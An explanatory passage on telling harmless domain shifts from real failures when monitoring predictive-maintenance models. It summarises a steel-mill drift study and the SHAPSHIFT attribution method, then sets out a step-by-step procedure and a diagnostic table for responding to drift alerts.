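Some changes affect the model's inputs and contributions but are harmless. When a steel mill switches to a thinner product, the forces, speeds and electric currents all change at once, which can look like a breakdown. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, tried to distinguish product changes from breakdowns in a mill that thins steel strip by passing it through four sets of rolls, called stands.

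The experiment used 10,000 samples from a simulator based on measurements at a real mill. The first 8,000 came from the mill's main product. Four blocks of 500 followed: a second product, that same product with bearings failing on stand 2, a third product and a fourth. Four standard anomaly detectors, trained on the main product, tended to flag the new products as well as the failure.

Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues' own method first looks for changes in the distribution of the currents and torques. It found all four changes, each 10 to 50 samples late. After each change, a classifier that sorts samples into normal and abnormal adapts to the new data in batches of 50, and the software plots each feature's contributions for each batch. The specialist checks whether the plots fit what is known about the machine. If they don't, the specialist goes back to the raw signals and the repair history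 to decide whether a new product or a fault caused the change.

An expert on the mill had named current and torque as the most important signs of bearing wear. On stand 2, the median contributions of both features fell when the classifier began adapting to the failure, to levels lower than for any of the new products. The median for current dropped below zero, so most readings of current now made the classifier less likely to call a sample abnormal. Such a reversal in a key feature is a good reason to look at the raw signals.

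The evidence is still limited. It comes from one simulated failure, and the only outside review was by an expert from the factory, who agreed with the results. When Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues tried to automate the check, it also flagged torque on stands 3 and 4, probably by mistake. Because the classifier adapts after each change, the plots also mix the effects of new data and a changed model.

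Counting abnormal samples may also have been an easier way to spot this failure, since the classifier learns from samples that someone has already labelled normal or abnormal. About 77% of the samples in the failure block were abnormal, compared with 6–13% for the new products. A batch of 50 would therefore contain about 39 abnormal samples instead of three to six. The plots would be more valuable if they also worked for milder failures, which the study didn't test.

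### What to do after a drift alert

The first step is to rule out a software change by checking that the current system still produces the same predictions and contributions for some saved old cases.

The next step is to check the inputs, which are the easiest to examine. As with a single turbine, the timing of a change and the readings of related sensors help distinguish a faulty sensor from a physical cause. Comparing the data with the same season last year avoids many false alarms. With hundreds of features, a few will seem to drift by chance.

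The next step is to compare the feature contributions on old and new data. If they haven't shifted, the drift doesn't affect the model's predictions, though it may still matter to whoever maintains the machine. Anyone who can't query the model has to skip this step.

The number of turbines above the alarm threshold can change while the average prediction stays the same, so checking only the average is not enough. If the average does change, the mix of cases may have changed. For instance, if the share of turbines with vibration above 4 rises from 10% to 20%, the average risk in the example model rises by 2.6 percentage points.

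*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find such causes. It uses a decision tree to sort cases into groups, then calculates how much the change in each group's share of the cases contributed to the change in the average prediction. In 250 comparisons of US census data from different states and years, this left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average. But for a model of breast cancer made up of 100 trees, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%, depending on which tree was used to sort the cases. Bewley and colleagues pick the tree that leaves the least unexplained, but another that does nearly as well might attribute the change to different groups.

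Outcomes come last only because they take the longest to arrive. They need checking even if everything else looks normal, since nothing else can reveal concept shift. When failures are rare, it takes a long time to see enough of them to judge the model. If the model correctly expects three failures in three months, there is still about an 8% chance of six or more. Maintenance can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm, if technicians replace a worn pad before it fails and don't note its condition.

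The table gives the most likely explanation for each combination, assuming that the software hasn't changed:

| Inputs | Contributions | Predictions | Outcomes | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Same | Same | As predicted | The drift is in features the model hardly uses | Check the sensor, but leave the model alone |
| Shifted | Same | Same | Not as predicted | A feature the model ignores may now matter | Retrain, and see whether the new model uses it |
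| Shifted | Shifted | Same | As predicted | Different features are driving the predictions, and their effects cancel out overall | Check accuracy separately for each type of turbine |
| Shifted | Shifted | Shifted | As predicted | The risk has really changed | Act on the predictions |
| Shifted | Shifted | Same or shifted | Not as predicted | A sensor is faulty, or conditions are unlike the training data | Go back to the raw signals before trusting the scores |
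| Same | Same | Same | Not as predicted | Concept shift | Retrain on recent outcomes |
| Apparently the same | Shifted | Same or shifted | Any | The features vary together in a new way | Compare pairs of features, not just single ones |

Until the outcomes arrive, several of these rows look the same. If the inputs, contributions and predictions have all shifted, the risk may really have changed or a sensor may be faulty. An engineer can often find out which sooner by reading a second sensor or inspecting a few turbines, including some with a low predicted risk.
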